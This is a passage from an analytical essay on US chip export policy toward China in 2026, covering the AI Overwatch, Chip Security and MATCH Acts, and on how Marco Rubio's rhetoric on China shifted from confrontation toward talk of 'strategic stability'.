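The administration was divided over chip sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month, according to a CNN report summarised in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, had increased scrutiny. Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) that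 House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus for limits.

On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, cleared three bills to join the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their terms:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
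- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December. H200 sales remained legal with a licence, although Nvidia had stopped making the chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain with Congress.

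The MATCH Act would matter most to the State Department. Its sponsor, Pete Ricketts, asked the question that prompted the near-peer remark in 2025. He promoted the bill again in June 2026 at a hearing where Rubio was the witness (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race*, 2026). The bill's logic is sound, since an American ban on chipmaking machines achieves little if China can buy the same machines from the Netherlands or Japan. But the Dutch government says the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). If it becomes law, American diplomats will have 150 days to persuade governments that resent the deadline.

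### How Rubio's language changed

In his first months in office, Rubio sounded much as he had at the hearing. In May 2025 he said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or studying in sensitive fields. Three months later, Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

By 2026 Rubio was spending much of his time explaining why the US and Chinese governments had to talk. Trump visited Beijing in May, and on 2 June Rubio told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there was "really not a choice". He said the aim was to "manage a period of strategic stability" while accepting "struggles, not just for years but perhaps for decades" (Sim, 2026, *US and China have 'no choice' but to talk despite 'long-term problems'*).

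Beijing also used the phrase "strategic stability". Xinhua's *Chinese FM says China, US should stay on course* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying Trump and Xi had agreed in May to build a "constructive bilateral relationship of strategic stability". Rubio adopted the shared phrase but used it more coolly, speaking of managing a period rather than building a relationship.

In July he met Wang in Manila to prepare for what he hoped would be a "very positive visit" by Xi to Washington, according to CNA's *Rubio meets Chinese foreign minister, discusses laying groundwork for Xi's US visit* (2026). IANS's *Rubio Confirms Xi's US Visit on Track Despite Major Differences with China* (2026) quotes him as telling reporters afterwards, "We have to have a relationship."

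Rubio defended Trump's decision to host Xi at the United Nations in September by repeating one of his best-known lines from the hearing, that relations between the United States and China would define the 21st century. IANS's *US-China relationship will define 21st century* (2026) adds that he cited Washington's contacts with Moscow during the Cold War as a reason for rivals to keep talking. At the hearing, he had used the Soviet Union to show how much more formidable China was. In his September remarks, he still promised to raise supply chains with Beijing and to keep working with Japan and South Korea to find other suppliers.

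During a visit to India in October, Rubio defended a possible meeting between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin and argued that critics needed a more mature view of foreign policy, according to *Marco Rubio Urges Maturity in Response to Criticism of Talks* (Fernandez, 2026).

One reading of this record is that Rubio gave up his hard line on China. Eighteen months after accusing China of cheating its way to power, he was preparing a state visit and speaking of "irritants". President Trump had also approved the sale of chips that the Biden administration had kept from China.

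The other reading is that he had always held both positions. He also said at the hearing that the two countries would have to deal with each other, and his June 2026 warning about decades of struggle is consistent with this reading.

The second reading explains his support for talks well, because nothing he said in 2025 ruled them out. It is less convincing on chips, where the administration dropped some of the restrictions he had defended to Rand Paul. His public statements cannot show whether he agreed, because a Secretary of State who wants to keep the job must defend the president's decisions in public or stay silent, even if he argues against them in private.
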